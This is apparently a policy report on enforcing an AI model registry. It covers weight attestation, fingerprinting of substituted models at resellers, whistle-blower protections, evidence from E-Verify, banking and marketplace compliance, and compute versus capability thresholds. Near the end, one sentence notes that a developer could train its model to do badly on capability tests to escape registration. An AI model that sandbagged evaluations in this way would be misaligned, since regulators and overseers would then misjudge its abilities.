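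Secure hardware could let a chip sign a statement of which weights it is running. A registry could store a hash of each model's weights, a short code computed from the file, without receiving the weights themselves. The buyer's software could then compare the signed statement with the hash to confirm which model the seller is serving, which a registry certificate can't do. In a trial with a small model answering 64 requests at once, using secure hardware reduced output by less than 3%. However, sellers would have to install the system, and those evading registration would do so only if their customers insisted.

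Newer research mostly tries to extract more information from a model's answers alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for detecting quantised, fine-tuned and fully replaced models, and compares it with older tests on three public APIs. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor uses secret material to check a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users see. According to the paper, similar models can behave very much alike, which limits any audit based on output.

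### Matching an unknown model to known ones

Fingerprinting compares an unknown model with known ones to find which it most resembles, without starting from a claimed identity. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box fingerprinting, which uses internal information such as weights, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only questions and the model's answers.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a black-box tool to test "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where their access comes from. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed the fingerprint check and another three deviated substantially from the official model. The "GPT-5" offered by two resellers gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

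Zhang and colleagues also built six endpoints, three honest and three serving a substitute model, so that they knew the right answers. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of its decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. For Gao's test, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. These are good results, but three kinds of substitution are a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

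The resellers were passing off cheap models as expensive ones. A developer evading registration might instead sell a powerful model under the name of a small, exempt one, but this would be unattractive because customers pay for power. It would be easier to offer the model under a new name and declare it exempt. Fingerprinting helps little in that case, because a newly trained model has no entry in the tool's database and the nearest match may be meaningless.

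Testing a model's answers helps more when somebody has adapted a known model. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question and compares how the two models' answers shift, to judge whether one model derives from the other. With an open-weight model, investigators can examine the weights directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) extracts broad patterns from the weights to distinguish model families and sizes, then finer patterns to distinguish closely related models. Officials could use such a method on the file the bank downloaded in the third test case.

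### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 offers on the market carry the name of a registered or exempt model, but five of them are unregistered models. Officials use a test that catches 80% of substitutes and gives false alarms on 5% of honest offers. These rates are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured for Gao's test. The table shows the results to expect on average.

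| What officials test | Unregistered models flagged | Honest offers flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 5,000 offers, once | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| The 254 flagged offers, with another independent test | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |
| Only 100 offers chosen on other evidence, 4 of them unregistered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 40% |

The tests would cost less than $5,000 at Gao's prices, but following up on the results would cost more. If each false alarm took ten hours to clear, 250 of them would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one official, and would annoy 250 honest sellers.

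Repeating a test removes many false alarms only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. An honest provider whose software makes its answers differ slightly from the reference will probably fail Gao's test every time. A different kind of evidence, such as log probabilities or the provider's own records, would be a better follow-up.

Officials should also choose their suspects before they test. Sellers who won't explain where their access comes from are reasonable first suspects. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs and found that individuals who did not disclose a clear identity ran 15 of them.

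### Products with an undisclosed base model

Outsiders have identified the model inside several commercial products, usually from clues much simpler than a statistical test.

In March 2026, users of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, noticed references to Kimi. When they pressed Cursor, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's own account by Rush, also identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor openly names Kimi K2.5 as the base of the later Composer 2.5 as well.

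The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 the same month. Within hours, developers found DeepSeek's name in its configuration file, according to *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. In September, the Saudi company HUMAIN announced a "100% Saudi Model", HUMAIN M3. Readers noticed that its parameter counts, 428 billion in total and 23 billion active, exactly matched those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. The man who had announced HUMAIN M3 then acknowledged that HUMAIN had built it on the MiniMax model.

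The origin of Agentaus 1, which the Australian company Trellis Data released in November, is still in dispute. A public fingerprinting site matched it to a DeepSeek model three times in a row, according to *中国一开源，全球都自研* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Three runs of one tool are weak confirmation, because the tool could make the same mistake each time. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, then switched off web search and reasoning, set the randomness to zero, and got some answers that matched DeepSeek's word for word or nearly so, according to Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026). The exact wording did not reappear in the public web application, where users can't change all those settings.

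Trellis told Information Age that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, the tool that splits text into tokens, and that a tokeniser contains no weights or knowledge. Trellis didn't comment on whether the model was built on DeepSeek. An agency with the power to demand training records could probably find out quickly.

None of these companies broke a registration law by staying silent, but the cases are encouraging for enforcement because the clues were easy to find. The cases probably also make detection look easier than it is, because a company trying to hide a model from the state would remove names from its files, and successful disguises don't become known.

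Identifying the base model can also help officials estimate training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Cursor told users that the base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, so the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25, well below a threshold of 10^26. This estimate is rough and relies on both companies' figures, but it is much better than guessing compute from the model's answers.

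### What a high benchmark score shows

A high score on a difficult benchmark is a good reason to ask an unknown developer with no registry entry how it trained its model. Reaching the frontier has usually taken a great deal of computing, and a developer with frontier results should be able to explain them.

A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model crossed a compute threshold, because training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given score fell by two-thirds each year, a score that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A small developer can also raise its model's score by training it on a stronger model's answers, letting it compute for longer before it replies, or including the benchmark's questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose.

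Two models can score similarly on one benchmark and very differently on another. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that one reseller seemed to be serving in its place. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%, but on AIME, a mathematics competition, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. An official who saw only the GPQA results might have thought the models equally powerful.

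A mediocre score also does not show that a model is exempt. An inefficient developer could use 10^26 operations to train a disappointing model and would still have to register it. Scores would be direct evidence only where the registration threshold is a level of capability.

### Employees and the laws that protect them

One honest engineer can tell officials more about a training run than thousands of test prompts.

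California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who only runs the training cluster might not be covered, and would then have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects any employee who tells the government about a breach of the law they reasonably suspect. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives similar protection and also covers former employees and independent contractors.

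US federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistle-blowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed protecting people who work on AI. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistle-blower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. A registration law could avoid most gaps in protection by covering anyone who reports a missing or false entry, including a cloud provider's staff, and by overriding confidentiality agreements.

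### Whether paying for tips works

Employees who are protected from dismissal can still lose a lot, such as the chance of another job in a small industry. Some American laws, such as the False Claims Act, therefore pay people for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. False Claims Act rewards are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Healthcare may differ in other ways, and the study could include only frauds that somebody discovered. Still, the gap is large and fits the explanation that people are more willing to take a risk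 if someone pays them.

A whistle-blower's reward depends on the size of the fine. New York's daily penalty for not filing would total $365,000 over a year, and 30% of that is $109,500, which a well-paid AI engineer could easily turn down. The total would also fall below the $1 million in sanctions that the SEC requires before it pays a reward. If a company with $14 billion in revenue were fined 1% of it, a reward of 10% to 30% would be $14 million to $42 million. Rewards therefore work well only alongside large penalties, unless the state pays a fixed sum from its own budget.

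Paid tips have a base-rate problem too. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than half of them from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year, mostly for information from earlier years. An AI agency would receive far fewer tips, but it would still need staff to sort them. It could ask tipsters for facts it can check, such as the cloud provider's name and the dates of the training run.

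### Customers, competitors and auditors

Customers see only how a model behaves, but there are many customers, and it was users of Composer 2 who noticed that it was built on Kimi. An agency could offer a public form for reporting suspicious models, even if buyers had no legal duty to check whether a model was registered.

Competitors are better informed, because they know how much compute a model of a given quality normally takes and they hire each other's staff. They also gain from a rival's trouble, so their complaints need checking. Accusations can also concern something other than compute. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Even if that were true, it wouldn't show how much compute Moonshot had used.

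Auditors with access to a developer's systems can check directly for unregistered models. They can read training logs, compare the hash of the deployed weights with the registered one, and use white-box fingerprinting to find out whether a "new" model is an altered copy of an old one. They can do this only at companies that let them in, so the law would have to require audits and give officials a say in choosing the auditor. A foreign developer could still refuse, but it would have to explain the refusal to any customer who asked for the audit report.

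## Whether third parties carry out the checks that existing laws require

Customers, cloud providers and online shops can expose an unregistered model only if they look for one, and a legal duty to look doesn't guarantee that they will. Hadfield supports a duty on buyers by comparing it to the duties of employers and banks. McKernon and colleagues cite the same two precedents and add pharmacies. Both describe what the law requires, but not how often people comply. The evidence on compliance is mixed, and the most detailed evidence is about employers.

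### What E-Verify catches

An employer that uses E-Verify enters a new worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status. The system compares them with government records and usually confirms within seconds that the worker is allowed to work in the United States. If the details don't match, the worker has ten working days to contact the authorities. The employer should dismiss anyone whose status stays unconfirmed.

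Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009) is a study that a research company carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. Westat surveyed 2,320 employers online, visited 109, interviewed 424 workers and analysed the records of 9.4 million checks. It couldn't observe the workers' true status, so it estimated the error rates with a statistical model. Its estimates for April to June 2008 come to this for every 1,000 checks:

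| Worker's true status | Confirmed at first | Not confirmed at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised | 931 | 7 |
| Unauthorised | 33 | 29 |

E-Verify wrongly confirmed about 54% of unauthorised workers (plausible range 37% to 64%), mainly because of borrowed identities. The system can check that a name and number belong to someone allowed to work, but not that the worker presenting them is that person. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* still describes this as the system's main shortcoming.

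False alarms were much rarer. About four in five initial mismatches were for unauthorised workers. But among authorised workers, 2.6% of those born abroad initially got a mismatch, compared with 0.1% of those born in the US. A later evaluation published by USCIS, the agency that runs the system, put the overall rate of mistaken mismatches at 0.3%.

A model registry would have a similar weakness, because a seller could give the identifier of someone else's registered model and the buyer's look-up would succeed. Impersonation should be harder than in E-Verify, though, because a registry would list a few dozen well-known developers instead of millions of workers.

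### How many employers check

E-Verify is voluntary for most employers, and only 14% had enrolled by June 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute, so states that make it compulsory are a better test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the system, compared the numbers of checks and new hires in four states that require every employer to check everyone it hires. It estimated that employers there checked 57.6% of new hires in 2015. The rate was 74% in Arizona, 69% in South Carolina, 46% in Alabama and 42% in Mississippi. Cato later found that it had probably overestimated South Carolina's rate.

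Some of those employers would have used E-Verify anyway. *States Taking the Reins?* (Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky, 2020) estimates what the laws added by using government records of checks from 2004 to 2016 to compare counties before and after their states passed a mandate. A mandate added 16.4 percentage points to the share of hires that employers checked. In the first full year after a law passed, the share rose by 23 points at firms with at least 20 employees but only 3 points at smaller ones.

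Small firms face much the same set-up costs as large ones but hire far fewer people. The Cato Institute notes that an employer has to learn a 17-page agreement and a 139-page manual. A registry look-up would be much simpler, but employers' record of carrying out checks still supports exempting small businesses that get their AI through a software supplier.

If employers check 57.6% of hires and the system catches 46% of the unauthorised workers among those checked, it catches about 26% of unauthorised workers overall. This estimate combines figures from different years and is probably too high, because unauthorised workers have good reason to apply to firms that don't check.

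The states that require these checks have done little to enforce them. Arizona has fined only three companies for employing unauthorised workers since its law took effect in 2008, the Migration Policy Institute reports. South Carolina audits about 2% of employers, according to The Island Packet. If that is the yearly rate and the state chooses at random, an employer can expect an audit about once every 50 years. Soon after enforcement began there, inspectors had found violations at fewer than 10% of the companies they checked, and no company had lost its licence, Fox News reported. The low violation rate seems inconsistent with the large share of hires that nobody ran through the system, but those hires may have been concentrated in firms the inspectors didn't visit.

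Size thresholds can complicate enforcement, as they have in Florida. WPTV's *'It's scary': Local businesses question validity of Florida enforcing E-Verify law* reports that 40 businesses were suspected of breaking the law, and that some of those that received warning letters said they had too few employees for it to apply. An agency enforcing AI registration should expect more of these disputes, because training compute is harder to determine than the number of employees.

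### What employers do with the answer

Westat found that at least 27 of 108 employers had misused the system by checking a job applicant, although the rules allow checks only after hiring. Of 42 employers that said they didn't generally do this, 35 had at least one worker who said it had happened. An applicant who is turned away after a mistaken mismatch may never learn why. Of 161 workers who discussed how their employer had treated them after a mismatch, 59 reported harm, such as delayed training or unpaid work.

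About 8% of the employers surveyed said they had never dismissed workers who received a final rejection from the system. Westat warned that the employers who agreed to visits were probably more law-abiding than those who refused, so actual compliance may be worse.

A buyer of AI models might also keep using a model after finding that it was unregistered, especially if changing suppliers is expensive. Officials could make this less likely by asking a sample of large buyers for their look-up records and for proof that they stopped using any model they found to be unregistered.

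Employers also have reason to doubt that checking protects them. The Cato Institute reports that the meatpacker Swift had used E-Verify since 1998, but a raid in 2006 found that 10% of its workers were illegal immigrants. In 2025, a police department in Maine hired an officer whom E-Verify had cleared but who lacked valid work authorisation. A spokesperson for the federal department that runs E-Verify called the police's reliance on it "reckless". Such cases are another reason for an AI law to protect buyers who check honestly.

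E-Verify has also gone offline during government shutdowns, from 1 to 9 October 2025 and for the whole of the 2018–2019 shutdown. A model registry that relied on live queries might have been unavailable for those nine days in 2025, and even buyers with local copies might have received no updates.

### What the mandates did to employment

The checks still had large effects. Ayromloo and colleagues found in payroll data that Hispanic employment fell by 8.7% after a mandate passed. In census survey data, employment fell by 19% among people who were probably undocumented. Hires of Hispanic workers fell by 13.9% and departures by 13.3%, so the threat of a check probably also discouraged people from changing jobs.

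Almost all of the fall in Hispanic employment was at larger firms, and Ayromloo and colleagues also found that some jobs moved from larger firms to smaller ones. Unregistered AI models could similarly shift towards buyers that don't check. But a developer can register, whereas an unauthorised worker usually can't get authorisation. A check that covers most of the market should therefore persuade many developers to register instead of looking for buyers that don't check.

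Some lawful workers also seem to have lost work. Employment fell by 13.2% among Hispanic people who were probably documented. Ayromloo and colleagues had to infer legal status from other characteristics, so part of this fall may have been among undocumented people misclassified as documented. Some employers may also have avoided lawful applicants who looked risky. In Westat's survey, by contrast, 17% of employers said E-Verify made them more willing to hire immigrants and only 2% said it made them less willing, though employers had an obvious reason to give that answer.

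The size of these effects is disputed. *Do State Employment Eligibility Verification Laws Affect Job Turnover?* also found that Hispanic employment fell, but found little change in hiring or departures. Ayromloo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their decision not to adjust for existing trends in each area. They argue that this adjustment hides effects that grow over time, and found no sign that Hispanic employment was falling before the laws passed.

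### Customer checks at banks

Banks have more to fear than employers, because supervisors examine them regularly and can impose very large penalties, but this hasn't always made them comply. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The failure was more in monitoring transactions than in checking identities, so it is most relevant to proposals for cloud providers to monitor how customers use rented chips.

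Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested identity checks in *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment published in 2012. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. These firms aren't banks, and many in the US had no legal duty to ask. But the method would suit a model registry, because officials could pose as a developer with no registration and see which cloud providers accept the job.

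The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 11 banks and reported in 2020 that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took less than 1% of operating expenses at each of the three largest and about 2% at each of the three smallest. Cloud providers big enough to host frontier training should manage such costs easily, since they would have only a few customers to check.

Such checks can also harm lawful customers. A GAO survey published in 2018 estimated that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. Some of those customers had probably done nothing wrong, but a bank loses little by closing a small account and risks a heavy fine by keeping a bad customer. An AI buyer deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar exempt model would face the same choice.

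None of this evidence separately covers the check Hadfield mentions, which is whether a business seeking an account or a loan is registered with the state. Banks probably do this check more reliably than they judge where a company's money comes from, because looking up a company is much easier. Looking up a model in a registry would be about as easy when the model plainly needs registration.

### Pesticides and electronics in online shops

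Online shops are imperfect gatekeepers, even though they are few and large and have software that can remove thousands of listings at once. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, Amazon agreed in 2018 to pay $1,215,700 to settle nearly 4,000 alleged violations involving the sale of illegal pesticides, many of them unregistered. That is about $300 per violation, a trivial amount for Amazon. In 2021 the agency was still ordering Amazon to stop selling particular pesticides.

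The government also sued eBay in 2023, alleging that the site had unlawfully distributed or sold at least 23,000 pesticide products. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case the following year under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A marketplace that only lists other companies' AI models might use the same defence, so Congress would have to state in the registration law that Section 230 doesn't apply.

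Online shops can act quickly when a regulator presses them. In October 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission said that major US online shops had removed several million listings for prohibited or unauthorised Chinese electronics, including security cameras and smartwatches. The shops also promised new procedures to keep such products out. The removals are encouraging, but the count doesn't show how many illegal listings remained, and the shops had carried millions of them until the commission stepped in.

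The lesson applies well to websites that host or resell access to models. A regulator could send the operators a list of suspended models and check the next day whether they had removed them. It applies less well to unregistered models that nobody has identified, because a shop can match a brand or an authorisation number far more easily than it can work out a model's training compute.

### Registers of data brokers

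Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require brokers to register, but don't require their customers to check that they have. Brokers' compliance therefore gives some idea of how developers might behave if a model registry relied on direct penalties alone.

In June 2025, two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, published a comparison of the four lists. Among companies that had registered as data brokers in at least one state, they found 524 missing from the Texas register, 475 from Oregon's, 309 from Vermont's and 291 from California's. The missing-entry problem thus extends to companies that had identified themselves as data brokers elsewhere, although the groups cautioned that not every gap is a violation, because the states define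 data brokers differently and a company may not operate in all four.

An AI agency could still easily find developers that may have failed to register. It could compare its registry with the developers that file in New York and Illinois, or with foreign registers, and write to any that are missing from its own. This would probably work well for foreign developers that have registered at home, but it wouldn't find a company that had registered nowhere.

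California fines unregistered data brokers $200 a day. Jerico Pictures, which traded as National Public Data, registered 230 days late and had to pay $46,000. The financial-data company S&P Global paid $62,600 after an administrative error left it unregistered for 313 days. So even a large company with plenty of lawyers can carelessly fail to register, like the domestic firm in the earlier test case. A customer who asked S&P Global for its registration number might have exposed the mistake within weeks, at no cost to the state.

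### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to imposing a duty on buyers of AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The duty falls on employers even though most of them rent these tools from software companies.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance with the law about four months after it took effect. A team of 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings provide little evidence about restaurants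 or warehouses.

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how it decides. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

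Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The law doesn't penalise a biased tool, but a published audit could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A developer that fears later regulation has a similar motive not to register its model, though keeping the registry confidential should weaken that motive.

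Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected all 116 public audits they knew of by early November 2024. Their paper, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), describes extensive difficulties in finding them. The city has no central list. A model registry would avoid that problem because a buyer would know where to look.

The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to its hotline, 75% never reached the right department. City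 officials also hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They have since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A registration threshold based on compute would be less subjective than New York City's definition, because it wouldn't depend on how each buyer uses the model. But buyers still wouldn't know how much compute the developer used. The city's hiring law also shows that an agency can miss violations in documents that are already public, so a registry office would need staff who can judge whether a developer's declaration of exemption is plausible.

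### App shops in China

China already requires something like a registry check for AI. Since January 2023, app stores have had to verify that apps which use AI to generate or alter content have completed any legally required filing or security assessment. In April 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told generative AI services to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. Users and officials can then look up the number on a public list.

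App stores have removed apps in large batches. Apple took more than 100 ChatGPT-like apps off its Chinese app store in August 2023, shortly before new rules on generative AI began to apply. In June 2025, the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing, but the total also covers other offences, such as digitally undressing people in photographs. Nobody has published the number of unregistered services that stayed online, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from these removals.

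The Chinese rules are mainly useful as an example of how to design a check. Displaying a registration number means users don't have to work out whether a model needs registration, and an app store can make the number a required field. But like a registry certificate, the number doesn't prove which model is answering. China's filing process for models involves safety testing and official approval, so it is closer to licensing than to registration. The Chinese regulator also has far more power over the country's internet companies than an American agency would have over Apple or Google.

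### Why some checks work better than others

The cases differ in many ways at once, so they can't show exactly how much each feature matters. The table lists the main differences.

| Regime | Who must check | How clear the duty is | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-Verify in four states | Every employer | Clear: check every new hire | 57.6% of hires checked in 2015 |
| New York City hiring law | Employers that use certain tools | Disputed: the employer decides | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit |
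| Unauthorised electronics | A few large online shops, among others | Mostly clear | Several million listings removed after official pressure |
| Data-broker registers | Nobody | Varies by state | Hundreds of companies possibly missing |

The best evidence is on the size of the gatekeeper. Ayromloo and colleagues compared large and small firms under the same laws and found that large firms respond much more. A registration law could use this by placing the duty to check first on cloud providers, model marketplaces and companies that resell access or build models into products.

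Having only a few gatekeepers doesn't ensure that they carry out checks. Amazon was able to check pesticide registrations but still sold illegal products for years. Electronics shops cleaned up their listings when the regulator made a specific demand and checked the response. But employers in Arizona had the highest checking rate of the four states, even though the state hardly ever fined anyone. Perhaps large firms follow a clear rule without much prompting. If so, officials should spend most of their time on unclear cases and on gatekeepers that profit from not checking.

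Automating a check makes it quicker but doesn't ensure that anyone starts it. Jenks, who supports making E-Verify compulsory, told a House committee that the system confirmed 97.8% of cases almost instantly in 2025. Employers still had to sign up and enter each worker's details. A model registry could remove the need to start each check by building it into the software that connects a business to an API. The check would then run unless staff deliberately switched it off.

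The clarity of the duty probably matters most for AI. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer sells to 200 businesses of equal size. If those businesses checked as often as employers in the four states, about 115 would discover a missing entry, compared with 10 at a 5% checking rate. Losing 115 customers would persuade almost any developer to register. But a customer that finds no entry will leave only if it knows the model needs one. Most employers who replied in New York City said their hiring tools were exempt. If the developer can say the same of its model, many of the 115 will accept the answer and stay.

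## Which developers and models each method would miss

Every enforcement method needs some leverage over the developer, such as a customer's contract, a cloud account or assets that a court can seize. The table shows how the five methods apply to the four test cases, assuming that the model is above the threshold and that each method takes its usual form: the buyer duty applies to commercial purchases, the sale ban to paid access, the customer check to cloud providers under the country's own law, and the procurement condition to government purchases.

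| Test case | Buyer duty | Condition of sale | Customer check | Procurement condition | Direct penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless domestic firm | Works once a customer asks | Works once someone notices | Works during training | Only if it sells to government | Work once someone notices |
| Foreign developer selling by API | Works unless it lies about the model's size | Weak: customers can withhold unpaid fees | Misses it | Only if it sells to government | Miss it |
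| Open-weight model run by a bank | Misses it, unless the duty covers use | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the condition covers contractors' own use | Reach only a domestic developer |
| Model used only inside its maker | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the maker rents its computing | Misses it, unless the contract covers internal models | Work if the duty starts before deployment and officials find out |

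Every method works to some extent against a careless firm, but a fine or a refund claim can't deter a firm that has never heard of the rule. Those methods correct the mistake after somebody discovers it, whereas a cloud provider's warning reaches the firm while it is still training its model. State laws with a $500 million revenue threshold would also exempt smaller firms from the largest penalties.

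The customer check misses the foreign developer only because that developer trains and hosts its model abroad. If the developer rented machines from an American company, that company could question it like any other customer.

In the third case, the bank has no seller to question, and no cloud provider is there to check on the bank. Lawmakers could extend the buyer duty to any commercial use of a model, however the business obtained it. A bank would probably comply, since it has lawyers and regular inspections. But a small firm with a few servers might never learn of the duty, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it didn't comply.

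### Laws that start at 10^26 operations

The table also assumes that the threshold covers the models its designers had in mind, which is now doubtful. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many were far below that level (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

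The figure covers both initial training and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26, which would be consistent with the word "most".

A model registry with a 10^26 threshold would have left out most of the models that one leading developer released this year. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same weakness because they require transparency reports only for models above that threshold.

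The revenue test in those laws doesn't extend them to any more companies, because it applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, as the definition quoted by the California Department of Technology shows. A company that earned $20 billion a year from ten models of 8 × 10^25 operations each would have no duties under any of the three laws. Anthropic is covered if its largest models exceed the compute threshold, but a slightly more efficient rival might not be.

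Kaplan's disclosure also makes it harder to infer a breach from a model's capability. An official who assumed in 2026 that a frontier Claude model must have taken 10^26 operations to train would usually have been wrong. A seller's claim that its excellent model is exempt is now quite believable, so a customer who finds no registry entry for the model has less reason to refuse to buy it.

The gap will probably widen as algorithms become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations this year using 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

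### Lowering the compute line

A legislature could lower the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above that threshold by the end of 2028, few enough for a registry office to handle easily if the entries are short.

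Finding developers that don't register would be harder. A 96-day training run that uses 10^25 operations needs about 3,000 H100 chips computing with 16-bit numbers, or about 170 Rubin chips computing with 8-bit numbers. The Rubin chips would fit in three racks, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford and satellites couldn't detect.

Compute is also a less informative measure of a model than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that initial training made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as training a model on a stronger model's output, and regulators often don't count the compute these methods use. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations to generate training data and 2 × 10^25 to train a model on it, and would cross a 10^26 threshold only if the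 law counted both.

Anthropic's own data show how much later training can improve a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same score after initial training, yet reached 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of finished capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 in initial training but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The index results come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to dismiss.

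### Thresholds based on capability

Registration could instead depend on what a model can do. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, which allows comparisons even between models tested on different benchmarks. A law could require registration of any model that scores above a set threshold, or within a set distance of the best public model.

Basing the registration threshold on test scores would largely solve the problem of models missing from the register, at least for models on sale, because anyone with API access can test a model, while almost nobody outside the company can measure its training compute. If the agency published a list of scores, buyers wouldn't have to run the tests themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scores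 337, and Amazon's Ergo scores 323. A rule covering every model within 50 points of the leader would include all three, and the threshold would rise with the leader's score without a new vote.

But a model's score on a capability test depends on how the tester runs the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that letting AI agents use more computing during a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A developer that wanted an exemption would choose a small computing budget. The law would have to set the budget and let officials repeat the test. Even then, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test.

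A developer learns a model's capability score only after training it, so a cloud provider can't use a capability threshold to demand a notice before training. The threshold would also miss secret internal models, because officials can't test a model they have no access to.

### Thresholds based on the company

The December disclosure strengthens Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies by their spending on AI research. A more efficient training method can quickly bring a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company that spends $5 billion a year would still exceed a $1 billion spending threshold. Auditors also already check companies' accounts.

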